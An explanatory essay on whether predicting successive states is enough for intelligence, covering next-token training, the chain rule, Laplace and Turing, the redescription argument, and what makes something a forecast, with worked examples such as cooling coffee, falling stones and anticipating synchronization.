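# Whether predicting successive states is enough for intelligence

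## The question and the terms it needs

Whether predicting successive states is enough for intelligence is a question in the philosophy of mind and the theory of artificial intelligence. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made it a public argument. They produce text by repeatedly estimating the next piece. The question also covers brains, thermostats and planets, which all change from one state to another in ways that a rule could in principle describe.

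In *What is Intelligence?*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas (2025) asks whether intelligence is a side effect of predicting well or the same thing as prediction. He argues that they are the same, broadly because he identifies a mind with the functions it performs, not the material it is made of. MIT's Poggio Lab, introducing an interview with him, summarizes his thesis as "substrate-independent prediction".

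Critics start from the same fact about language models and reach the opposite conclusion. Tyler Austin Harper wrote in The Atlantic in June 2025 that the models produce text by "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another", and denied that they understand anything. Kelsey Piper quotes this line to attack it in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*. Melanie Mitchell is more guarded. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, she observes that the models do superbly on some problems but fail on similar ones, and suggests that this is because networks that learn by mimicking human language are limited.

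A third position is that "it predicts the next state" describes every process, including human thought, and so cannot settle whether a process is intelligent. Scott Alexander comes close to this position in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, where he argues that a human brain predicts the next sensation at the same level at which a language model predicts the next word. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) makes a narrower point with a thermostat. The thermostat is "just" a strip of two metals that bends with heat, but this explains how it responds to temperature and does not show that the response is unreal.

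### States and transition rules

A state is a description of a system at one moment, detailed enough for the purpose at hand. It must contain whatever the next step depends on and can leave out the rest. For a cup of coffee on a desk, the temperature may be enough. *State over Tokens* (2025) applies this idea to computation, where state "encodes what is needed to continue the process", and quite different histories can end in the same state. Coffee at 74 degrees will cool in much the same way whether it has cooled from 80 or just been microwaved from 20.

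A transition rule is a function that gives the next state from the present one. Suppose a cup of coffee stands in a room at 20 degrees, and every minute it cools by a tenth of the difference between its temperature and the room's. At 80 degrees the difference is 60, so the next state is 74, the one after it is 68.6, and so on down towards 20. A next-state description represents a process as a rule of this kind applied repeatedly. The rule may also give probabilities for the possible next states instead of a single next state, as it must for dice and, in practice, for weather.

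Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out probabilistic rules of this sort for English in 1948, as Williamson (2026) recounts in *AI and humanity's long conversation*. In one version, the state is the last word written. Shannon opened a random book at a random page, read until he found that word, and copied down the word that followed it. Then he did the same for the new word. His sample begins "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER". Each word can plausibly follow the one before it, but the whole is meaningless because a one-word state holds too little information about the preceding text.

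Longer states pose a different problem because many reasonable phrases have never appeared anywhere, so there is nothing to count. When Williamson searched Google for "tickled an echidna", he found no instances. A usable rule for English therefore has to assign probabilities to what comes next in texts that nobody has written before.

### How a language model learns to predict text

A language model is a rule of that kind. It reads and produces tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Williamson splits the sentence "I've never tickled an echidna!" into ten tokens, dividing "tickled" into "tick" and "led", and "echidna" into three parts. The model takes the tokens so far and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

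Developers start with random values for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, so at first the model spreads its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary. They then run it on a large amount of existing text. After each batch, they adjust the parameters so that the model would have given a little more probability to the tokens that actually came next. Williamson gives the example of a small model being trained on Shakespeare. Prompted with "to be or not", it produces near-random letters after 200 of these steps and continues with "to be some of you shall know" after 2,400.

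Developers try to reduce the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If that probability was 0.5, the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. If it was only 0.01, the loss is about 4.61. The loss is zero when the model gave the right token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so confident mistakes increase the loss most. Losses on successive tokens add up. If the model gave one token a probability of 0.5 and the next a probability of 0.01, it gave the pair a probability of 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, and −ln 0.005 is about 5.30, the sum of the two separate losses. Lowering the total loss on a text is therefore the same as raising the probability that the model gives to the whole text.

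Log loss also rewards a model for being uncertain when the context doesn't determine the next token. If two tokens are equally likely to come next, a model that gives each a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69, while a model that gives one 0.9 and the other 0.1 has an average loss of about 1.20. No model can average below 0.69 in this case, and this minimum is called the entropy. An accurate predictor, in this sense, assigns probabilities that match how often each outcome occurs, and it may still fail to name the next token half the time.

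To generate text, the program draws a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The text so far is the state, and the model together with the random draw is the transition rule.

All this belongs to pre-training, the first stage of development. When Piper typed "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that had only been pre-trained, it continued the sentence with some invented history instead of answering. Developers of current chatbots add a second stage, post-training. They train the model on examples of instructions and good replies, and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely. Piper says "next-token predictor" is no longer a fair name for the result.

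### Five meanings of "it predicts the next state"

The sentence can mean at least five things, and a good deal of the quarrel comes from sliding between them.

Saying that a system predicts its successive states can mean simply that it evolves by a rule. Cooling coffee does this, since each temperature fixes the next. One can say that the coffee "predicts" its own temperature a minute from now, but this adds nothing to the statement that it cools in a regular way.

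It can also mean that an observer can predict the system. Harbour authorities, for example, print tables of high water months ahead, but the skill belongs to the people who compile the tables, not to the sea. A system can follow a rule without being predictable in this sense. The balls in a lottery machine obey ordinary mechanics, yet nobody can tell which will drop out.

A weather service, unlike the coffee or the sea, produces forecasts, which are about some other event and can turn out wrong. When the service gives a 70 per cent chance of rain in Leeds tomorrow, the number is about the weather in Leeds, not the next state of the service's computers. Forecasting is easy to confuse with merely producing the next item in a series. Garrin McGoldrick, in an article that Stephen Downes summarises, separates the two with a pair of chess programs. One names the move that a grandmaster would most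 likely play. The other picks the move with the best chance of winning, and has learned partly from its own games. Both produce a next move, but only the first program forecasts what somebody else would do.

The same distinction applies to a single language model. During pre-training, the model assigns probabilities to the next token of an existing text, and the actual token shows how far off they were. When the model generates text, there is no existing token to compare against, and the token sampled from its probabilities becomes the next part of the text. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) complain in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that people often conflate these two phases, and they trace different kinds of failure to each.

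Prediction can also refer to a system's history, meaning that prediction error shaped it. Someone who buys a new car brakes too hard for the first few days. Each stop differs from what the driver expected, the foot adjusts, and within a week the braking is smooth. This explains how the skill arose but leaves open what now goes on inside the driver. Alexander makes the same point about evolution, which selected human beings for survival and reproduction, though a person doing arithmetic need not be thinking about either. He thinks learning by prediction, in both brains and language models, is likewise distinct from the workings of the mechanisms it builds.

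Finally, it can mean that the system represents the future internally. Two people moving a sofa picture it turning on the landing before they lift it, see that it will jam, and take the legs off. They are acting on a representation of something that has not happened. *Predictive representations* (2024) distinguishes two forms that this can take. A system may hold a model of how things change and run it forward, which will answer almost any question about the future, given enough computing time. Or it may store answers to certain questions, which is quick but useless for any others. A commuter who can trace the morning traffic street by street has a model to run, while one who knows only that leaving after eight means being late has a stored answer.

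A language model clearly evolves by a rule and was shaped by prediction error. Its outputs in pre-training are forecasts of other people's text. Only experiments can settle whether it represents the future internally. The third position applies universally because it uses the weakest of these meanings, that the system evolves by a rule. The claim that prediction is intelligence has to mean at least forecasting, because the weakest meaning would absurdly make the coffee intelligent.

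### Conditions, evidence and definitions

A necessary condition for something is one it must have, as a fire must have fuel. A sufficient condition guarantees the thing, as being a square guarantees being a rectangle. Evidence makes the thing more likely without being required for it or guaranteeing it. Smoke is evidence of fire, for example, but either can occur without the other.

Agüera y Arcas's equivalence makes accurate prediction both necessary and sufficient for intelligence. The sufficiency thesis, that whatever predicts accurately enough is thereby intelligent, matters most here. Williamson makes a similar claim when he writes that a system very good at next-token prediction "necessarily has some sort of understanding". Despite the word "necessarily", this makes good prediction a sufficient condition for understanding. His example is a proof in a geometry textbook with one symbol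 hidden. Any mathematician can see that the symbol must stand for a point, but identifying which point with near certainty requires knowing some geometry and reading the previous page.

The critics' inference, the dismissal from prediction, goes further than denying this thesis. Even if prediction is not sufficient for intelligence, a particular predictor might still be intelligent, just as having four legs is not sufficient for being a horse, though horses have four legs. Anyone who concludes that language models are not intelligent has to name something else that intelligence requires and show that the models lack it. Critics who say "it just predicts the next token" use the word "just" to assert that the models lack something, but they do not show it.

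Another, modest view is that accurate prediction is evidence of intelligence. The strength of that evidence depends on what else could have produced the accuracy, just as a perfect exam score is weaker evidence of ability if the answers leaked.

A definition of intelligence, which states what intelligence is, should also be kept separate from a test for it, which is a procedure whose result counts as evidence. In the Turing Test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a machine. Rapaport (2026) notes in *Has AI Succeeded?* that people often take a pass as a sign of intelligence, and that some hold that language models have passed but are still not intelligent. Their view is coherent only if passing the test is not the definition of intelligence. Agüera y Arcas distrusts the view because it relies on this separation. He sees no scientific way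 to justify the claim that something appears intelligent on every test anyone can devise and yet is not intelligent.

Definitions of intelligence are partly proposals. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) borrows a method for judging them from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. He held that when science replaces a loose everyday word with an exact one, we should ask whether the replacement is satisfactory, since it makes little sense to ask whether it is true. A satisfactory replacement is close enough to ordinary use, exact, fruitful for research, and simple. It can still depart from ordinary use to some extent, as when zoologists rightly stopped counting whales as fish. But no one would accept a definition of intelligence as speed over 100 metres, however exact, because it is unrelated to what people use the word to mean.

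This section starts with two working definitions of intelligence. The goal-based definition, close to one that the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007, is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The predictive definition is the ability to make accurate forecasts about a wide range of things. The sufficiency thesis is true by stipulation under the predictive definition, so the only question left is whether that definition is a good one. Under the goal-based definition, the thesis could be false, since a system might forecast everything without pursuing any goal.

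Neither definition mentions consciousness, which means having experiences such as pain or the look of red. People often confuse consciousness with intelligence, and Piper suspects that some who object to token prediction really mean that the models are not conscious. But a newborn baby presumably feels a good deal though it can solve very few problems, and a chess program that beats every human player may feel nothing. Agüera y Arcas equates prediction with intelligence, but he lists whether it feels like anything to be a chatbot as a further question. Even an accurate account of how a system gets from one state to the next does not by itself show whether any of those states involves experience.

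## How any process can be written as next-state prediction

The claim that every process predicts its next state rests on elementary mathematics, which is easiest to follow where chance plays no part. Suppose that someone drops a stone from a height of 100 metres. Ignore air resistance and round gravity to 10, so that the stone gains 10 metres per second of speed every second. Its state is a pair of numbers, its height and its downward speed. In each second it falls by the speed it had at the start of that second, plus another 5 metres because it is speeding up. The transition rule f therefore turns (height, speed) into (height − speed − 5, speed + 10). Any deterministic process, meaning one whose present state fixes the next, has the same form:

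s(t+1) = f(s(t))

From (100, 0), the rule gives (95, 10) after one second, (80, 20) after two and (55, 30) after three. The rule stays the same and only the state changes.

The state must include more than the stone's present height, because the next height also depends on its speed. A stone falling past 80 metres at 20 metres per second will be at 55 metres a second later, while a stone just released from 80 metres will be at 75. The previous height can replace the speed, because two heights a second apart show how fast the stone is moving. The next height is then twice the present height, minus the previous height, minus 10. Heights of 100 and 95 lead to 80, and heights of 95 and 80 lead to 55, as before.

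### Putting the past into the state

Storing some of the past in the state works for many processes besides falling stones. Take the series 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 and so on. If the state is only the latest digit, no deterministic rule can give the next one, because 0 is sometimes followed by another 0 and sometimes by 1. If the state is the latest two digits, each state has exactly one successor. State 00 leads to 01, 01 leads to 10, and 10 leads back to 00.

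The same step works for any series whose next value depends on the last k values. The state becomes the list of those k values, and the rule computes the next value, adds it to the list and drops the oldest. If the next value depends on the entire past, the state is the entire past and the rule drops nothing. The state can also include hidden variables that affect the next value, or the rule can treat their effects as random.

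*RLVR-World* (2025) uses this flexibility to put text, video and the forces in a robot's joints into one next-token format. It encodes images as tokens and sorts continuous measurements into bins of equal width. The paper covers the case where the next state depends only on the present state and action, and notes that the method extends to longer histories.

The guarantee that any process can be written as next-state prediction is easy to meet, so it supports only limited conclusions. A complete history never repeats, because it keeps growing, so a rule that predicts from the complete history can fit a single run just by listing what happened. For example, a rule could list last year's lottery draws by giving the numbers that came after the first draw, then the numbers that came after the first two, and so on. The list would be correct for every draw last year but wouldn't help predict next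 Saturday's.

### Chance and the chain rule

For a random process, the rule gives probabilities for the next state, and the chain rule of probability guarantees that such a rule exists. The chance that two things both happen is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. In symbols, with the bar meaning "given", P(x1, x2) = P(x1) P(x2 | x1). Now treat the first two items as a single event and add another in the same way: P(x1, x2, x3) = P(x1, x2) P(x3 | x1, x2). Repeating this up to n items gives

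P(x1 … xn) = P(x1) P(x2 | x1) … P(xn | x1 … xn−1)

Each factor on the right is the probability of the next item given everything before it. Together the factors form a transition rule whose state is the history so far. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of them, derives next-token prediction from the same identity.

The chain rule also applies to what people say. Suppose that a woman leaving her office on a Friday says "See you Monday" with probability 0.6, "See you tomorrow" with probability 0.1 and "Good night" with probability 0.3. Her first word is "See" with probability 0.7. After "See", "you" is certain. After "See you", the probability of "Monday" is 0.6 divided by 0.7, or about 0.86. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.6, the probability of the whole phrase. A rule that predicts each next word with these probabilities therefore produces each farewell as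 often as she does.

The chain rule lets us write the probability of a speaker's sentence as a product of next-word probabilities, whether or not she chooses her words one at a time. She may remember that it is Friday and settle on the whole phrase before she speaks. The chain rule also works backwards, starting with the probability of the last word, followed by the probability of each earlier word given the later ones. That doesn't mean she composes her sentences from the end, and neither version is evidence of the order in which she thinks.

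In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan accept that every distribution over sequences, including sequences that record careful planning, has a next-token predictor that matches it. They call this the most tempting defence of next-token prediction, but point out that it concerns only what a predictor could represent, and that training may still fail to find the matching one.

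### Laplace and Turing on predictable machines

The idea that the whole world might work like the stone is much older than computers. The French mathematician Laplace gave a lecture in 1795 that grew into *A philosophical essay on probabilities*. In the essay, he urged readers to regard the present state of the universe as the effect of the previous state and the cause of the next. He imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the position of everything at one instant, and could carry out the calculation. Nothing in the future or the past would be uncertain to it. Later writers called this intelligence Laplace's demon.

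Laplace's demon would calculate the future of the universe as people who compile tide tables calculate the tides. Laplace's own example of such a calculation is Halley's comet. Alexis Clairaut calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path and, after immense labour, predicted that it would pass closest to the sun at about the beginning of April 1759. It did so in mid-March, a few weeks early.

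Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, applied the idea to machines that people could build. His discrete-state machines click from one definite state to another. He granted that strictly no such machines exist, since everything moves continuously, but he found it convenient to treat things like light switches this way, because their positions between on and off hardly ever matter. His example is a wheel that clicks round a third of a turn every second unless someone stops it with a lever, and that lights a lamp in one of its three positions. A small table gives the next position for each present position and lever setting. If nobody touches the lever, the lamp repeats the pattern off, off, on, which is the series 0, 0, 1 again. The wheel's three positions correspond to the three pairs of digits.

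Anyone who has the table, the starting position and the inputs can work out every later state. Turing compared this to Laplace's idea of predicting the universe, but thought prediction was more practical for discrete-state machines. In the universe, moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. Discrete-state machines do not magnify small errors in this way. Digital computers are discrete-state machines like the wheel, though the one then running at Manchester had about 10^50,000 states and the wheel had three.

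Turing did not think that following a table prevented a machine from thinking. He considered the argument that people cannot be machines because no set of rules covers everything they do, and replied that it may confuse two kinds of rule. Rules of conduct are precepts that a person can be aware of and act on, such as stopping at a red light. Laws of behaviour are laws of nature as they apply to a human body, such as that a man will squeak if you pinch him. A next-state description is a law of behaviour, so it can describe a person who is not consulting it.

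A system that learns can be written as next-state prediction if its state includes whatever learning changes. Turing argued that the full rules of a learning machine never change, because they cover how it will react whatever its history, and that learning alters something less basic. A language model's parameters change throughout training, for example, but if the state includes them, every training step follows the same fixed procedure.

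### A language model as a special world model

Researchers often contrast language models with world models. A world model usually means internal structure that mirrors how some part of the world works and that a system uses to produce its outputs. A robot might use one to predict what will happen to a cup if it pushes the saucer. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that general intelligence needs world models and that predicting tokens will not provide them. In *From Tokens to States*, an opinion paper from June, Dubois (2026) replies that a language model already is a world model of a very restricted kind.

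Dubois formally defines a "world model" as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probabilities of the next state for each state and action, and a distribution over starting states. For a language model, the state is again the text so far, and the only kind of action is choosing a token, which the transition function appends to the text. If the state is "Two and two make" and the action is "four", the next state is certain to be "Two and two make four". The language model supplies the policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state.

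Dubois acknowledges that the transition function is then trivial and that all the content lies in the policy. But the same states, actions and transitions fit anything else that produces text, including a novelist, Shannon picking words from random books, and an untrained network, which differ only in their policies. Fitting a language model into this framing is therefore no evidence that the model has learned anything about the world. Dubois suggests that the framing predicts internal representations of the world, and cites experiments that have found them. Since a network that had learned nothing would fit the framing equally well, the evidence for those representations has to come from the experiments alone.

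The paper lists five restrictions that separate language models from world models in general. A language model's states are strings of discrete tokens, and each of its actions is a single token. It rebuilds its picture of the situation from the text at each step, whereas a general world model would store it. It learns from raw text, without records of which actions led from one state to another. Its usual architecture, the transformer, suits discrete tokens especially well. These restrictions are more informative than the formal definition because other systems lack them, so they could affect what language models can do.

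### What the construction leaves open

Whoever writes a next-state description chooses the states. For a woman speaking, the state might be her words so far, the activity of every neuron in her brain, or just her topic and mood, and the rule for predicting the next state will be far more exact for some of these than for others. Some philosophers hold that, with enough freedom in assigning states, any object computes anything. The writer also chooses the size of the step. The chain rule holds whether each item is a letter, a sentence or a chapter, so one could call a novelist a next-chapter predictor, and "next" would then not imply short-sightedness.

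*Next token prediction is a misleading term* argues that the phrase wrongly suggests a language model works out each token only at the last minute. The calculations a model performs on one token also contribute to its predictions of all the later ones, and training adjusts those calculations to improve all of those predictions.

The construction also leaves open how a system computes the rule. A rule is only a pairing of inputs with outputs, and different procedures can produce the same pairing. Turing wrote a program for the Manchester computer using 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict its reply to an untried number. A printed table of its replies would have the same next-state description as the program, but it would need about 10^16 entries, and collecting them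 from the machine at two seconds each would take about 600 million years.

Knowing a trained model's task tells us just as little about its method. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes research at Anthropic into how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which is a next-token task because the line break is a token. The model represents quantities such as the number of characters so far as positions on coiled curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. Nobody could have worked out this method from the words "next-token prediction". *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) argues more generally that the phrase describes how developers build and train the models but is not enough on its own to answer even simple questions about their outputs.

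No one could store the rule for English as a list, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 possible texts of only ten tokens. Keeping the whole text in the state also takes a lot of computation. *Large Language Models* notes that in models built on attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates tokens to one another, the computation needed to process a text grows with the square of its length. Doubling the length therefore quadruples the computation.

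Every series has a next-state description, including series that no digital computer can get entirely right, even with unlimited storage and time. One such series comes from numbering all possible computer programs and writing 1 for each program that would answer "yes" to at least one question and 0 for each that never would. A result that Turing published in the 1930s implies that no digital computer can get this whole series right.

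Someone who knows a rule may still be unable to say what comes next. Turing thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to assuming that a mind that knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. He said that his machines often surprised him, largely because he had not done enough calculation to know what to expect.

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has written that many tasks that demand intelligence in people "can be reduced to next-token prediction with a sufficiently performant model". The chain rule guarantees this reduction for any task whose solution someone can write down, so we learn little from the fact that a difficult task has a next-token rule. The difficulty is in obtaining such a model.

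Finally, a rule that fits what a process does when left alone may not predict what it would do if someone interfered. For example, two lamps could both flash 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1. A turning wheel switches on Turing's lamp, and a light sensor switches on the other after any two dark seconds. If someone lights each lamp by hand for the fourth second, Turing's lamp next flashes in the sixth, because the wheel has kept turning. The other lamp flashes in the seventh, after two dark seconds.

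The rule that uses pairs of digits as states matched both lamps until then. It has no entry for the pair 11, which never occurs in the undisturbed series. When the lamps reach the familiar pair 10, it predicts 0 as the next digit, which is right for the lamp with the sensor and wrong for Turing's. More data from undisturbed lamps would not help, because they always flash identically.

The same gap can appear in trained models. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) argues that a model can assign high probability to the sequences it encounters without capturing what causes what, and so may fail when someone intervenes. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) warns that a model may predict plausible sequences without learning what effects actions would have. Neither paper claims that language models must lack this knowledge. The first says they have some internal representations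 of objects, spatial relations and basic physics, but describes these as fragile.

### The redescription argument

Applied to the dispute about intelligence, the mathematics yields what can be called the redescription argument:

1. Every process that unfolds in time has a next-state description.
2. Some of these processes are intelligent, such as a mathematician at work, and some are not, such as a falling stone.
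3. A description that fits everything, intelligent or not, gives no reason to count a system as either.
4. In its weakest sense, "it predicts the next state" means only that a system has a next-state description.
5. In that sense, therefore, the sentence gives no reason to think that a system is intelligent and no reason to think that it is not.

The mathematician has a next-state description even if she has free will. The argument does not require Laplace's view that even the freest choice has a cause, only that there are probabilities for what she will do next. If someone denies that such probabilities exist, a list of what she did, like the list of lottery draws, is still a next-state description of her day.

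Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows exactly why a universal description is no evidence. Let I stand for "the system is intelligent" and D for "the system has a next-state description". Then

P(I | D) / P(not I | D) = [P(D | I) / P(D | not I)] × [P(I) / P(not I)]

The term on the left is the odds that the system is intelligent once we know D, and the term at the far right is the odds before we knew it. The fraction between them is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of D for intelligent systems divided by its probability for other systems. Since D is true of every system, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Someone who thought a system was 20 per cent likely to be intelligent should still think so after learning that it goes from state to state by a rule.

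Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 per cent of intelligent systems can solve unfamiliar geometry problems and only 10 per cent of other systems can. The likelihood ratio is 9, so learning that a system can solve them raises the probability that it is intelligent from 20 per cent to about 69 per cent. Learning that a system can be described as next-state prediction leaves the probability at 20 per cent, because any process can be described that way. The description therefore supports neither critics who dismiss language models because they predict nor enthusiasts who argue that the models must be intelligent because brains also go from state to state.

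Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call the critic's half of this mistake the Redescription Fallacy. The critic concludes that a system cannot have some mental capacity because its workings can be described as simple operations. By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, and a brain could not think because it is a collection of firing neurons. They allow that the inference would be sound if the critic also had evidence that a system fitting that description cannot have the capacity. They think the question is whether the simple operations, suitably organised, carry out the same processes as a mind, and that answering it requires experiments on trained models.

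Sceptics about language models have made a similar argument. *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language* (2021) observes that the same kind of network does well on human languages and on programming languages, which certainly come from explicit grammars. It concludes that linguists can learn nothing about how human language works from the success of these "universal mimics". This argument depends on an empirical finding about what networks can learn, whereas the chain rule holds for any sequence. But the principle is the same, because if a method fits everything, its success in one case does not show what is special about that case.

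Calling a process "just" next-state prediction doesn't make it less powerful, as a parallel with pi shows. A computer program is a string of digits, and mathematicians generally believe that every finite string of digits appears somewhere in pi, as 265 does from the sixth decimal place. If so, any program is "just" a position in pi. (To avoid relying on this belief, we can use 0.123456789101112…, which contains every whole number by construction.) A position is a harmless whole number, but the program found there can still do harm when it runs.

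The reasoning fails because the position has to contain all the information that was in the program. A string of a thousand digits typically first appears around the 10^1,000th place, so writing down its position takes about a thousand digits. Looking up the string and running it gives the same program, whether it regulates a pacemaker or wipes a disk. Similarly, If Anyone Builds It's *Aren’t AIs just predicting the next token?* points out that a picture stored as 1s and 0s can still show a red flower.

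### Whether "predictor" means something stronger

People who call a language model a predictor usually mean more than that it has successive states, since coffee has those too and they would not call it a predictor. This objection is fair to what many of them intend, and it challenges the fourth step of the argument, which applies only to the weakest sense of "predictor".

*Against LLM Reductionism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists some stronger claims that people may have in mind, including that the models rely purely on rote memory, that they cannot make or carry out plans, and that nothing sophisticated goes on inside them. Such claims are true of some systems and false of others, so their likelihood ratio need not be 1, and the redescription argument does not refute them. But they need separate evidence. Producing one token at a time is no evidence that a model cannot plan,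 since an architect dictating a plan also produces one word at a time. The post holds that some of the claims are false for at least some models, that others are uncertain, and that nobody is justified in being sure of any of them.

"Predictor" also has a narrower sense, meaning something that guesses what somebody else would do, as McGoldrick's chess programs do in Downes's summary. This sense fits GPT-2, which Piper tried in The Argument, much better than it fits current chatbots, which have been through post-training. Used this way, the label describes something definite about a system, but it doesn't specify what the system must be able to do to guess well.

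Defenders of language models can also claim more than the chain rule supports. When Alexander says that people are predictors too, he relies on predictive coding, the theory that brains learn by constantly guessing their next sensory input and correcting the errors. Further research in neuroscience could overturn that theory, but human speech could still be described as next-word prediction.

A critic who says that a model "just predicts the next token" may change the meaning of the claim partway through the argument. The critic may defend it by pointing out that the model emits tokens one by one, then conclude that the model has only memorised its training text. One way to find out which meaning the critic is using is to ask what discovery would make them withdraw the word "just". A critic who means that the model only memorises can answer, for instance by naming a kind of problem that was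 absent from the training text and that a memoriser could not solve. If no discovery would count, the critic means only that the model's behaviour can be written as next-state prediction, which is also true of the critic's own behaviour.

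## What a system must do to make predictions of its own

A stone dropped from 100 metres passes 95 metres after one second, but it doesn't produce the figure 95 or any other description of where it will be. A bystander who calls out "95" as the stone leaves the ledge has produced such a description, and it may be wrong. Five conditions capture most of the difference between the stone and the bystander.

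### From falling to forecasting

A forecast has to be distinct from the event it is about. When a bystander shouts that a stone will pass a certain height, either the shout or the stone's passing that height could happen without the other. The stone does not forecast its own next position, because nothing in it represents that position beforehand. A system can still forecast itself. When a runner tells her family that she will finish the marathon in four hours, the forecast is about her own body, but telling them is a separate event from finishing.

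A forecast also has to come before the event, or at least before the forecaster has access to the outcome. A doctor who says on Monday that a fever will break by Wednesday meets this condition. A thermometer showing 39 degrees does not, because it registers a fever the patient already has. By the second, looser standard, a language model's probabilities in pre-training still count as forecasts even if somebody wrote the next token in 1850, because the model has no access to that token when it assigns them.

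A prediction must be capable of being wrong, so something has to determine what it is about and what would make it correct. Lightning is distinct from thunder and comes before it, but does not predict it, because a flash is not mistaken if nobody hears thunder afterward. A child who counts the seconds after a flash and says the thunder will come on six is wrong if it comes on nine. Nothing sets such a standard for a falling stone. If a gust blows it off course, a bystander's prediction of its fall is wrong, but the stone has not made an error.

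Someone in Cairo who says every evening that tomorrow will be dry can be wrong, though he rarely will be. But he would say the same thing whatever the sky looked like. A fisherman who expects a gale when his barometer drops is sensitive to evidence, because he would have expected something else if the reading had been different.

Finally, a forecaster may use its errors to correct later forecasts. The fisherman doesn't do this if he keeps his rule after twenty calm nights on which he expected a gale. The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking things from imperfect measurements, does. *On strong anticipation* (Stepp and Turvey, 2009) describes it as a predictor containing a model of the process, paired with a corrector that tunes the model. Suppose a filter forecasts that a ship will be 500 metres further east at the next radar sweep, and the radar finds it 520 metres further east.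 The filter raises its estimate of the ship's speed, so its next forecast is further east than it would otherwise have been.

A system can forecast without correction, although it needs correction to learn. A weather service that stopped revising its methods would still issue forecasts. A language model can still give probabilities for the next word of a newspaper article after its developers stop adjusting its parameters.

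### A system that runs ahead of its driver

These conditions are harder to apply to an effect that the physicist Henning Voss described in 2000, which physicists call anticipating synchronization. One system drives another, and the driven system reaches each state first. In the simplest version, the two obey these equations:

x′(t) = −a x(t) + f(x(t − d))

y′(t) = −a y(t) + f(x(t))

The left-hand sides are the rates at which x and y change. When a is positive, the term with a pulls each of them back towards zero. The function f can make x chaotic, so that tiny differences in its state soon grow large. The driver, x, responds to its own value from a time d earlier. The driven system, y, responds in the same way to the driver's current value and has no effect on the driver.

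Let g(t) = x(t + d) − y(t), the gap between where the driver will be after a time d and where the driven system is already. The driver's equation holds at every moment, so at time t + d it becomes

x′(t + d) = −a x(t + d) + f(x(t))

Subtracting the equation for y removes f(x(t)), which appears in both, and leaves

g′(t) = −a g(t), so that g(t) = g(0) e^(−at)

If a is positive, the gap shrinks exponentially, whatever f is. With a = 1 per second, a gap of 8 falls to about 0.05 within five seconds, and from then on y is almost equal to the value x will have after a further time d. If a were zero, the gap would stay constant, and if a were negative, it would grow.

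Shahverdiev, Sivaprakasam and Shore give this derivation in *Analytical Investigation of Anticipating Chaos Synchronization in Time-Delayed and Cascaded Systems* and extend it to chains. A third system that takes its input from y, as y does from x, runs 2d ahead of x, and the nth driven system in a chain runs nd ahead. They suggest using the effect for fast prediction, "because no computation is involved".

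The driver's present value affects y at once but affects the driver itself only after a time d, so y can run ahead without any information travelling back from the future. Two cooks with the same recipes would show the same pattern if one started each order as it came in and the other started ten minutes later. The first cook's dishes would always be ten minutes ahead, but we wouldn't say she had foreseen what the second would cook. If a waiter knocked over the second cook's pan, nothing in the first cook's pans would have given warning of it. The derivation has the same limit, because it assumes that the driver obeys its equation throughout the time d.

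The driven system stores a single present value, a running total of the inputs it has received with older inputs counting for less, and no list of the driver's past values. But it shares a and f with the driver, and *Anticipated synchronization* (Calvo, Chialvo and colleagues, 2004) describes the effect as predicting a system using a similar copy. One could reasonably call such a copy a very good model.

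The driven system need not be a copy of the driver. In another version, the delay is in the driven system, which receives the input k(x(t) − y(t − d)), where k is the strength of the coupling. If we treat the earlier value of y as a forecast of x now, this input is proportional to the forecast error, and it pushes y to reduce that error. The first version has no such comparison, and its gap closes only because the leak gradually removes the effects of different starting points. Stepp and Turvey used the second version to connect a chaotic driver with three variables to a simple oscillator with two, like a weight on a spring, and the oscillator still ran ahead of the driver.

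In *Signal Prediction by Anticipatory Relaxation Dynamics*, Voss (2015) later removed nearly all resemblance between the two systems, using a method he calls "model-free". He coupled a single leaky variable to a recording of a volunteer's finger pulse. The variable ran ahead of the pulse by 31 or 42 milliseconds, depending on how he measured the lead, and anticipated every peak but not the minor dips. With smoothed random numbers, it correctly anticipated 75 per cent of the peaks, by 400 milliseconds on average. The random numbers themselves are unpredictable, but smoothing spreads each one over the signal that follows it, so the present signal already contains part of what comes next.

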